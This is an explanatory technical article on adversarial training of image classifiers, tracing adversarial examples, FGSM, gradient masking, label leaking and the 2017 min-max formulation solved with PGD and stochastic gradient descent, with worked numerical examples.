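# Adversarial Training as a Min-Max Problem Solved by Stochastic Gradient Descent

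## Adversarial examples and the first attempts to train against them (2013 to early 2017)

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. At each step of training, an attack algorithm looks for the change that most harms the current model's performance, and the model then learns from the altered input, in place of the original or alongside it. Researchers developed the method on image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Mathematically, the method combines two opposed searches, one for the worst change to the input and one for the best model. Its success depends on how well the first search works, because a model can also score well in training when the attack is weak.

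### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list x of d pixel values, and returns one of k labels. A neural network computes this label using a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. Its last layer usually applies a softmax, which turns the raw scores of the k labels into probabilities that add up to one, and the network returns the label with the highest probability.

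Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a single example. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Ideally one would minimise the average of this loss over every input the network will ever meet (the risk). Nobody has all those inputs, so practitioners minimise the average over a training set and hope that the result carries over. This is empirical risk minimisation. The standard tool for it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a small batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, and moves θ a short distance the opposite way:

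$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here η is the step size. Each entry of the gradient ∇θL is the rate at which the loss rises as one parameter increases and the image stays fixed. Training moves the parameters against this gradient to lower the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL holds the parameters fixed instead and has one entry per pixel. An attack changes the image in the direction of ∇ₓL to raise the same network's loss. Backpropagation, which carries derivatives backwards through the layers, can find either gradient with about as much computation as one training step.

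Most of the early experiments used two small datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Each pixel has three colour values, so d = 3,072. Both datasets have 10,000 test images. ImageNet is far larger, with over a million photographs in a thousand categories.

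An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool the classifier, so a definition of robustness has to limit the changes. The most common limit lets the attacker change every pixel by at most ε. The allowed images then form the ℓ∞ ball around the original image x, which is a cube centred on x. Papers report ε on two scales. On MNIST, they usually scale pixels from 0 to 1 and use an ε such as 0.3, almost a third of the way from black to white. In colour images, each value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a typical ε is 8, also written 8/255, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

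### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d$$

This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, and searched over the weight until the network assigned label l. The procedure worked on every image they tried, on small MNIST networks and on AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet network at the time. AlexNet classified a set of randomly chosen photographs all as "ostrich" after each was altered this way.

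Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the digits barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The weakness lies in particular directions, which random sampling around an image will almost never find.

The same images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks on each. Images computed against a network from one half raised the error of a network from the other half to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. An attacker can therefore fool a network without knowing its parameters. An attack is called white-box if the attacker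 knows the parameters and can compute ∇ₓL, and black-box otherwise. In a transfer attack, the simplest black-box attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on his own network and submits them to the target.

The same paper reports the first adversarial training of a neural network. The team mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool. A small MNIST network reached a test error below 1.2% on clean images, against 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). The method helped only when the team also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each hidden layer. The aim at this stage was better generalisation, and generating examples with L-BFGS was too slow for large experiments.

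### One step along the sign of the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples to linearity, and this explanation led to an attack that needed much less computation. Take a linear score w·x with one weight per pixel. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, and if no pixel may change by more than ε, the shift is greatest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of wᵢ. If the d weights have average magnitude m, the shift is εmd, so it grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. With 784 pixels, an ε of 0.25 and an average weight magnitude of 0.1, the score moves by almost 20, although no pixel changes by more than 0.25.

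Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. So one can treat the loss as linear near x:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The sum falls apart into one small problem per pixel, and the answer to each is to push the pixel by the full ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

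$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes a single gradient and moves the input to a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations. If the linear approximation were exact, the loss would rise by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, where gᵢ are the components of the gradient.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels y = ±1, FGSM finds the exact worst case because the loss depends on the image only through one linear score. The worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and b is a constant. A logistic model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had a 99% error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25. For deep networks, FGSM is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how close to linear the loss is over a distance ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness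 of Neural Networks (2016)* notes that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest adversarial change.

In 2014, FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) to misclassify 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this large ε by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits. They then trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss at the FGSM image, recomputing the attack against the current parameters at every step. This reduced the error under FGSM to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, so the direction of the changes mattered. Adversarial training also reduced clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

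They described the procedure as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, which is literally true for logistic regression. For the maxout network, 17.9% is the error under a single attack, the same one used to generate the adversarial training examples, so it is weak evidence about the error at the worst point in the cube. The confidence scores were another possible sign of trouble. When the new network misclassified an attacked digit, it gave its wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%.

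### Worst-case objectives, old and new

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trace worst-case objectives back to Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory around the 1940s. Wald proposed choosing the decision rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the states of the world one cannot rule out.

Robust optimisation turned the same idea into a branch of applied mathematics. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, introduce it with a linear programme, which minimises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b. In practice A, b and c come from measurements, and a solution that is optimal for the measured values can be useless for slightly different ones. The robust version fixes an uncertainty set of possible data and minimises the worst value of c·x over that set. Robust problems are sometimes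 equivalent to familiar ones; for example, least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients has the same solution as plain least squares guarded against bounded errors in the data matrix. The term ε‖w‖₁ in the logistic formula is similar to that penalty, but it is inside the loss, and its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide margin.

In November 2015 two groups applied the worst-case objective to neural networks. Shaham and colleagues derived it from robust optimisation, using the ball around each training image as the uncertainty set. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, posed it as a contest between a learner and an adversary. Both sought parameters that minimise the sum, over the training examples, of the largest loss any allowed change can cause. Both dropped the clean half of the mixed objective of 2014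 and updated the network on attacked inputs only. Huang and colleagues justified this update with a proposition that, almost everywhere, the gradient of the largest loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst input.

To find the worst input, both groups went back to the linear approximation. A neural network's loss is not concave in the pixels, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum even when a higher one exists elsewhere in the ball. Shaham and colleagues call the exact search "intractable in general". It would also be slow, since training needs a new search for every image at every update. They estimate that a single gradient step already doubles the training time, and a twenty-step search would multiply it by about twenty. The linearised problem has a closed-form solution for each common way of measuring the size of a change. In the ℓ∞ ball, the solution is FGSM (Shaham and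 colleagues write the expansion in x, while the 2014 paper confusingly describes linearising around θ). If the limit is on Euclidean length, the solution is a step along the gradient. If it is on the sum of the absolute changes, the solution changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry, which was enough to fool an MNIST network on some digits.

The reported gains were large. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 altered digits that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified. After ℓ∞ training, the network classified 80% of them correctly. With changes of Euclidean length 1.5, Huang and colleagues raised MNIST accuracy under their strongest attack from 7.4% to 86.2%. They measured 83.6% for the 2014 method.

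However, both evaluations used only one-step linear attacks, and one of Huang's CIFAR-10 results should have raised suspicion. Adding batch normalisation, a routine rescaling of activations that speeds up training, to an ordinarily trained network raised its accuracy under the strongest attack from 41.0% to 73.8%. The adversarially trained network with the same addition reached 75.9%. Batch normalisation was not designed as a defence, and it probably made the one-step attack less accurate. If so, the evaluation could not distinguish a robust network from one that was only hard to attack in this way.

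### ImageNet, multi-step attacks and leaked labels

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to an Inception v3 image classifier on ImageNet and also tested the classifier against attacks not used in training. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions. They drew ε at random for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability.

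For testing they also used attacks of several steps. Their basic iterative method repeats a small FGSM step of size α and clips the result back into the ball after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

With α = 1 and ε = 16 this takes twenty steps. It is essentially the method that later work called projected gradient descent (PGD). A second version, which steps repeatedly towards the least likely label, fooled ordinary networks more than 99% of the time. The table gives Kurakin and colleagues' measurements of the share of attacked ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly at ε = 16.

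| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, away from true label | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network did nearly as well against the attack it had trained on as it did on clean images, where its accuracy was 77.6%. The training did not help against multi-step attacks, and in the last row the defended network did slightly worse than the undefended one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this took a lot of computation, produced no robustness, and lowered accuracy on clean images. They wondered whether much larger models might be necessary.

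Kurakin and colleagues also found that FGSM can be misleading as a test of robustness. A network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 88.7% of those attacked with FGSM at ε = 8. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and it alters the image in such a simple, regular way that the network can learn to infer the label from the alteration. They called this label leaking. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the resulting pattern is less predictable. They found some label leaking in the MNIST classifier of 2014 too, but it affected only 79 of 10,000 test images. They advised against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate any defence.

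They still saw some protection in one-step training, because multi-step adversarial examples transferred poorly between models. Between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random initialization, FGSM examples transferred in more than half of cases, and examples from the many-step, least-likely-label attack in about one case in seven. An attacker without access to the parameters would therefore do best with one-step attacks, which the trained network resisted.

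### Why single-step training failed

That argument held for about six months, until Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) re-examined the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found that its robustness to one-step attacks was partly illusory. Two of the ImageNet researchers were part of this group.

Training on FGSM examples minimises the loss at the point FGSM finds, and a flexible network can make that loss small in two ways. It can become robust, so that no point in the ball has a high loss. Or its loss surface can become so sharply curved near each image that the gradient at x no longer points towards the high-loss inputs. FGSM then returns a harmless image, and the training loss falls while the adversarial loss stays high. Because the attack depends on the parameters that training adjusts, SGD can lower its objective by weakening the attack, which researchers call gradient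 masking.

Tramèr and colleagues supported this with measurements. They divided the loss reached by the one-step attack by the loss reached by a multi-step attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. The ratio averaged 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The directions of the two attacks were also less similar on the trained network, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The trained network's gradient was larger on average, 0.17 against 0.10, so the loss had not simply become flat around each image, which would have been a good thing.

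The transfer results show that the adversarially trained network's gradient was misleading. At ε = 16, one-step attacks computed from the network's own gradient gave an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack computed on an undefended network, Inception v4, and then transferred gave 36.3%. An attacker who knows the target's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. On the ordinary Inception v3, the attack using its own gradient gave 69.6%, against at most 43.8% for transferred images. Examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, so training had degraded the attack. Taking a small random step before the gradient step, to get away from the distorted region around x, made a stronger one-step attack than FGSM at the same ε.

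To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the attacked images using other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot influence. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers had no access to its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues considered robustness to such black-box attacks a more tractable goal at ImageNet scale than white-box robustness, which remained an open problem.

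The more direct remedy, a better search during training, did not look promising in early 2017. The one serious attempt on ImageNet had failed. Mądry and colleagues write that one would expect the maximisation to be intractable, and that earlier researchers had concluded it was and therefore linearised it. The usual tests did not reveal how far this approximation fell short. The encouraging figures of 2014 and 2015 all came from one-step attacks, usually the one used in training or a similar one, and such tests give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The true value could be far lower, as on ImageNet, where testing the same network against one more attack reduced its accuracy from 73.9% to 1.5%.

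## The 2017 formulation and its inner maximisation

Mądry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attempted the better search in 2017. They first defined what a robust classifier must achieve against every allowed change, then asked whether any algorithm could find one. Two groups had already reached the same objective in 2015. Mądry and colleagues newly claimed that gradient methods solve it well enough for deep networks, and they supported this with experiments on the inner search.

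### The objective and its symbols

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss of a network with parameters θ on the altered image x+δ, whose correct label is y. The change δ has one entry per pixel. The perturbation set S contains every change the attacker may make. For the ℓ∞ ball, that means every δ with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on the image. 𝔼 is the average of this maximum over pairs (x, y) from 𝒟, the distribution of labelled images that the classifier will be used on. The result, ρ(θ), is the adversarial loss, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that minimise it. In practice the average is taken over a training set, as in ordinary empirical risk minimisation.

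Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a separate δ for each image, knowing θ, x and y. The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so the adversarial loss can never be lower than the ordinary loss. This is why the objective needs no separate clean term like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that replacing the maximum with an average over random changes gives ordinary data augmentation.

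S is meant to capture changes that don't alter the content of a picture, and the ℓ∞ ball only roughly does this. The 2017 paper uses the ball because earlier work did, and leaves richer notions of similarity to future research. The 2018 notes list several alternatives, including small rotations and shifts, and changes that barely affect the activations inside a second network.

### Attack, defence and what a small value guarantees

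With θ fixed, the inner maximisation is the problem of attacking a given network. The outer minimisation is the problem of training a network to withstand that attack. This formulation also covers earlier methods. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner problem, the multi-step attacks of Kurakin and colleagues are more thorough attempts, and training on FGSM images means solving the outer problem with a linear approximation of the inner one. One can also compare attacks by the loss they reach.

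With cross-entropy loss, if the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, about 0.693, no change allowed by S can fool the network on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker runs. This is because a network that answers wrongly gives some other label at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2. Since losses are never negative, the share of images whose inner maximum reaches 0.693 cannot exceed ρ(θ)/0.693, where ρ(θ) is the average inner maximum. An adversarial loss of 0.07 would limit the vulnerable share to about 10%.

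This guarantee holds only for the true maximum. Practitioners can usually compute only the measured adversarial loss, which is the loss at the images a particular attack finds. It can equal the adversarial loss or understate it, so a measured value of 0.07 guarantees nothing unless the attack comes close to the maximum. Schmidt, a member of the MIT group, calls finding the best possible attack the "crucial point" in his slides on the method.

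A high loss, on the other hand, does not always mean a wrong answer. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) gives an example with four labels, of which "dog" is correct. The network gives one altered image probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat. It gives another 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the other labels. The network misclassifies the first image, with a loss of 0.71, and classifies the second correctly, with a loss of 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the second image and conclude that the attack had failed. Solving the inner problem exactly can therefore miss an adversarial example when there are more than two labels, although a maximum loss below 0.693 still rules one out.

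For some choices of S, no classifier can reach a low adversarial loss. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and ε is at least 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier must then give all of them the same answer. Mądry and colleagues use this to criticise a result of Shaham and colleagues, who had reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.7 because their attack, FGSM, had not found the grey image. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so the true accuracy could be little more than 10%.

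### Why the order of min and max matters

Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle point problem, which is a loose use of the term. Strictly, a saddle point of a function g(θ, δ) is a pair (θ, δ) at which changing θ alone cannot lower g and changing δ alone cannot raise it. If such a pair exists, minimising over θ and maximising over δ give the same value in either order. The 2017 objective does not require a saddle point to exist, and whether training approaches any kind of equilibrium is a separate question for convergence theory.

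Without such a pair, the order of moves matters. Suppose g(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with both numbers between −1 and 1. If the learner commits first, the learner's best choice is θ = 0. The attacker then picks δ = 1 or δ = −1, and the value is 1. If the attacker commits first, the learner sets θ = δ and the value is 0.

In the min-max objective, the learner chooses the network's parameters first and the attacker responds to them, which the course slides *Adversarial examples* describe as a "second player advantage". Training has to imitate this order, so it needs a new attack each time the parameters change. If the order were reversed, the attacker would alter the training images once and the learner would then fit a network to them. A large network might fit those fixed images almost perfectly and still fail against a new attack on its final parameters.

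### A case with an exact answer

For logistic regression, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution, which Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. With no constant term in the score, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. The strongest ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

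With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.25, the original margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The absolute weights sum to 3, so the attacker can reduce the margin by up to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 by lowering the first pixel, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative one. The table compares the original input with the four corners of the square of allowed inputs.

| Input | Margin | Loss |
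|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), original | 1.50 | 0.201 |
| (1.25, 0.25) | 2.25 | 0.100 |
| (1.25, 0.75) | 1.75 | 0.160 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 1.25 | 0.252 |
| (0.75, 0.75), worst | 0.75 | 0.387 |

The worst input is (0.75, 0.75). Its loss of 0.387 is below 0.693, so no attack with ε = 0.25 can change the answer. The attacker would need ε = 1.5/3 = 0.5 to reduce the margin to zero.

FGSM finds the same corner. The gradient of the loss at x is about (−0.365, 0.182), so its signs are (−1, +1). The linear approximation underestimates the loss at that corner, predicting 0.338 when the true value is 0.387. This error doesn't change the result, because the attacker needs only the signs of the gradient, and for a linear score those are the same at every point.

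The answer depends on the perturbation set. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay (2018)* notes that, on a linear model, a step along the actual gradient causes nearly the same error rate as FGSM with less total distortion. In the example, the FGSM change has a Euclidean length of about 0.354 and reduces the margin by 0.75. A step of the same length directly against w reduces it by 0.79, but moves the first pixel by 0.32, which is more than this attacker is allowed.

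### Why deep networks have no such formula

Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off, the scores are a linear function of the pixels. When a change to the image switches a unit, the coefficients of that function change, and the gradient may change sign in many pixels at once. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and finding the exact worst input generally requires accounting for every linear piece that intersects the ball.

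Two ReLU units and a single pixel are enough to defeat FGSM. Suppose that a change δ between −0.5 and 0.5 gives the margin

$$m(\delta) = 1 - \delta + 3\max(0,\, \delta - 0.1) - 4\max(0,\, -\delta - 0.1)$$

At δ = 0 the margin falls as δ grows, so FGSM steps all the way to δ = 0.5. But the slope reverses at δ = 0.1, and at δ = 0.5 the margin is 1.7, higher than the original 1.0. An attack that takes small steps from zero settles near δ = 0.1, a local maximum of the loss where the margin is 0.9. The true worst case is δ = −0.5, where the margin is −0.1 and the classifier is wrong. A small-step attack reaches it only if it starts below δ = −0.1, as 40% of uniformly random starts do. The chance that ten random starts all miss it is about 0.6%.

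### Projected gradient descent

The attack that Mądry and colleagues chose, projected gradient descent (PGD), combines small steps with a random start. For one image it works as follows:

1. Draw a starting point x⁰ uniformly at random from the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
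4. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values outside the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, and use the last point.

Apart from the random start, this is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, with their clipping as the projection in step 4.

In the linear example, suppose the random start is (1.1, 0.4) and α = 0.1. The signs are always (−1, +1), so the attack passes through (1.0, 0.5), (0.9, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7). The fourth step would lead to (0.7, 0.8), but the projection moves the point to (0.75, 0.75), the exact worst case, where it stays after further steps.

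The 2017 paper prints the update with the gradient at the original x. Taken literally, this would repeat the same direction at every step and lose the advantage over FGSM. The gradient has to be taken at the current point, as in the 2018 notes and *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression (2021)*. The name "projected gradient descent" is also misleading, because the attack increases the loss and is descent only on the negative loss. Cevher adds that practitioners use repeated FGSM steps with a projection instead of true projected gradient steps. Using the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose, since a pixel moves by α however small its gradient is, and stays still only if the gradient is exactly zero.

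Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. The steps total 0.4 and 14, but the cubes are 0.6 and 16 wide, so a pixel that starts at one face cannot reach the opposite one. For some later tests, they took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, so each pixel could move up to 2.5ε in total, enough to cross the cube and still move along its boundary.

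### What 100,000 restarts found

In the one-pixel example, the result of the attack depends heavily on where it starts. If real networks behaved the same way, a single PGD run would be weak evidence about the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained against PGD.

They first ran PGD 20 times on each of a set of test images, starting from random points in the ball around the image. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a few steps. For each image, the 20 runs ended at similar losses, especially on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off at much lower values on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones.

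A larger experiment used five test images from each dataset. For each image, the group started PGD from 100,000 random points and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses again formed narrow clusters without extreme outliers, so no run found a point that was much worse for the network than the points the others found.

To check whether all these runs had reached the same maximum, the group measured the distances and angles between the end points. The distances were close to those expected between two random points in the ball. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, that is about 6.9 in Euclidean length, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees, which is also typical of unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The attack had found many maxima that were far apart but had similar losses.

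The group also measured the loss along straight lines between maxima. It was highest at the two ends and dropped by a constant factor towards the middle, so the ends were separate peaks. But the loss stayed well above that of a random point in the ball along the whole line. High losses therefore extend beyond a few isolated spots, which may be why PGD reaches them so reliably.

Some of the changes that PGD found even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Overall, the changes aligned less with that gradient as they grew larger. FGSM uses only this gradient, which helps explain why it fails at large ε.

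Mądry and colleagues compare the clusters with a common belief about ordinary training, that the many local minima of a network's loss over its parameters are about equally good. On this view, the inner problem is tractable in the same practical sense as ordinary training, because the search does not have to find the global maximum as long as almost any local maximum is nearly as high.

Their accuracy figures for MNIST fit this view less well. The adversarially trained network was 93.2% accurate against one PGD run of 40 steps. Accuracy fell to 90.4% when the attacker could choose the most damaging of 20 runs, and to 89.3% with 20 runs of 100 steps. Giving the same attack more computation therefore raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%. The clusters are consistent with this increase, since a small difference in loss decides the outcome for an image that the network barely classifies correctly.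 But five images per dataset are too few to show how often this happens, and a single run clearly understates the error.

### The conjecture about first-order attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these experiments that no first-order attack will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack, and the designer need not train against each new one. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. As further evidence, they reported that networks trained against PGD also resisted a range of other attacks in tests.

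Mądry and colleagues justify the restriction to first-order attacks by comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers usually promise security only against attackers whose computation grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key. Mądry and colleagues limit the attacker's information instead, because researchers do not yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems. They consider this limit realistic because nearly everyone in the field optimises with gradients, and variants of SGD are the most effective way to train deep networks.

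The comparison clarifies the kind of claim being made, but the support for it is weaker than in cryptography. Cryptographers can often tie a system's security to a specific problem, such as factoring large numbers, that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. In 2017 only experiments on two small datasets supported the conjecture. The term "first-order" is also broad, because an attacker who uses only gradients can still take them from a different loss function or a different network. The paper's phrase "*guaranteed* robustness" is therefore too strong for a conjecture, and later researchers tested the claim with stronger attacks and exact methods.

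"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist. Random restarts can limit the share of starting points that lead to such a maximum, but not its height. If none of 100,000 restarts finds one, that share is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. In many dimensions this excludes very little. Inside the 784-dimensional cube for MNIST, a cube with sides 98% as long fills only about one eight-millionth of the volume. Gradients can lead the attack into a small region from outside, so volume alone does not determine whether restarts will find it. But if the gradients nearby are zero or misleading, even the largest feasible number of restarts may not find the maximum.

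Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST against ℓ∞ changes, then attacked it with PGD under a limit on Euclidean length. PGD found no adversarial examples even at lengths as large as 4.5, although changes of that size can alter the digit itself. The first version of their paper counted this as significant resistance, but in the revised version they concede that PGD had greatly overestimated the network's robustness. The likely cause is that the network's first layer had learned to set pixels below a threshold to zero, so small changes to those pixels had no effect on the loss and produced no gradient. An attack that used only the network's predictions, without gradients, found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

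## Training by stochastic gradient descent on attacked inputs, 2017

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation for one image and one fixed network. The outer minimisation must then change the parameters θ to reduce this maximum on average over the data. SGD is the natural tool, but it requires the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to θ. Backpropagation computes the gradient of a loss at a given input and cannot directly differentiate a search over all the inputs in a ball. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran the search first and took the ordinary gradient at the image it returned.

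### The training loop

Training starts from random parameters and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch B of labelled images from the training set.
2. Attack each image xᵢ in the batch with PGD against the current parameters, from a new random start, to find a change δᵢ.
3. Hold the attacked images xᵢ + δᵢ fixed, so that they count as constants from here on.
4. Compute the average loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to θ.
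5. Move θ a short distance against this gradient.
6. Discard the attacked images and return to step 1.

Steps 4 and 5 together make the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Without the δᵢ, this is ordinary SGD. The loop predates 2017. Goodfellow and colleagues had already recomputed their attack at every update, and the two groups of 2015 had already dropped the clean images. The new part was the attack in step 2, which took many small steps from a random start instead of one large step, as earlier attacks had.

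The attacked images in step 3 depend on θ, because PGD follows the gradients of the current network, but the loop ignores this dependence when it computes the parameter gradient. In the code of the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the attack function detaches the perturbation from the calculation before returning it. With sign steps this loses nothing, since a tiny change in θ almost never flips the sign of a gradient entry and so almost never changes the attacked image. Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem for the broader claim that a step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss, though Cevher notes that a corollary they drew from the theorem has since been proven wrong.

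The tutorial recommends the random start in step 2 because the network could otherwise learn a loss surface whose gradient misleads the attack only at the original image. Mądry and colleagues used one start per image because each pass through the training set draws a new one, and they saw no benefit in using more. The tutorial adds that many practitioners mix some unaltered images into the batch, which tends to improve clean accuracy slightly.

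The main drawback is the extra computation. An ordinary SGD update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes. The 7-step attack used on CIFAR-10 therefore needs seven pairs to build the attacked batch and an eighth to update the parameters, so a training run that would have taken one day takes about eight. With the 40-step attack used on MNIST, training takes about 41 times as long as ordinary training. Ten restarts per image would have raised the CIFAR-10 factor from 8 to 71.

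### One update in the linear example

The logistic classifier with w = (2, −1) shows what an update does. For the input (1, 0.5) with label +1 and ε = 0.25, the worst allowed input is (0.75, 0.75), where the margin is 0.75 and the loss 0.387. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights, at an attacked input x′ with label +1 and margin m, is

$$\nabla_w L = -\frac{x'}{1+e^{m}}$$

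With m = 0.75, the fraction 1/(1 + eᵐ) is about 0.321, so both entries of the gradient are about −0.241. A step of size 1 changes the weights to about (2.241, −0.759).

The absolute values of the weights still sum to 3, so the attacker can reduce the margin by 0.75, as before. But the margin at the original input has risen from 1.5 to about 1.861, so the worst-case margin is about 1.111. The worst-case loss falls from 0.387 to about 0.285.

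An ordinary SGD step with the same step size, taken at the unaltered input, would have given the weights (2.182, −0.909) and a worst-case loss of about 0.326. The weights move less in this step because the gradient is smaller where the classifier is more confident. The sum of their absolute values also grows to 3.09, which lets the attacker change the classifier's output more.

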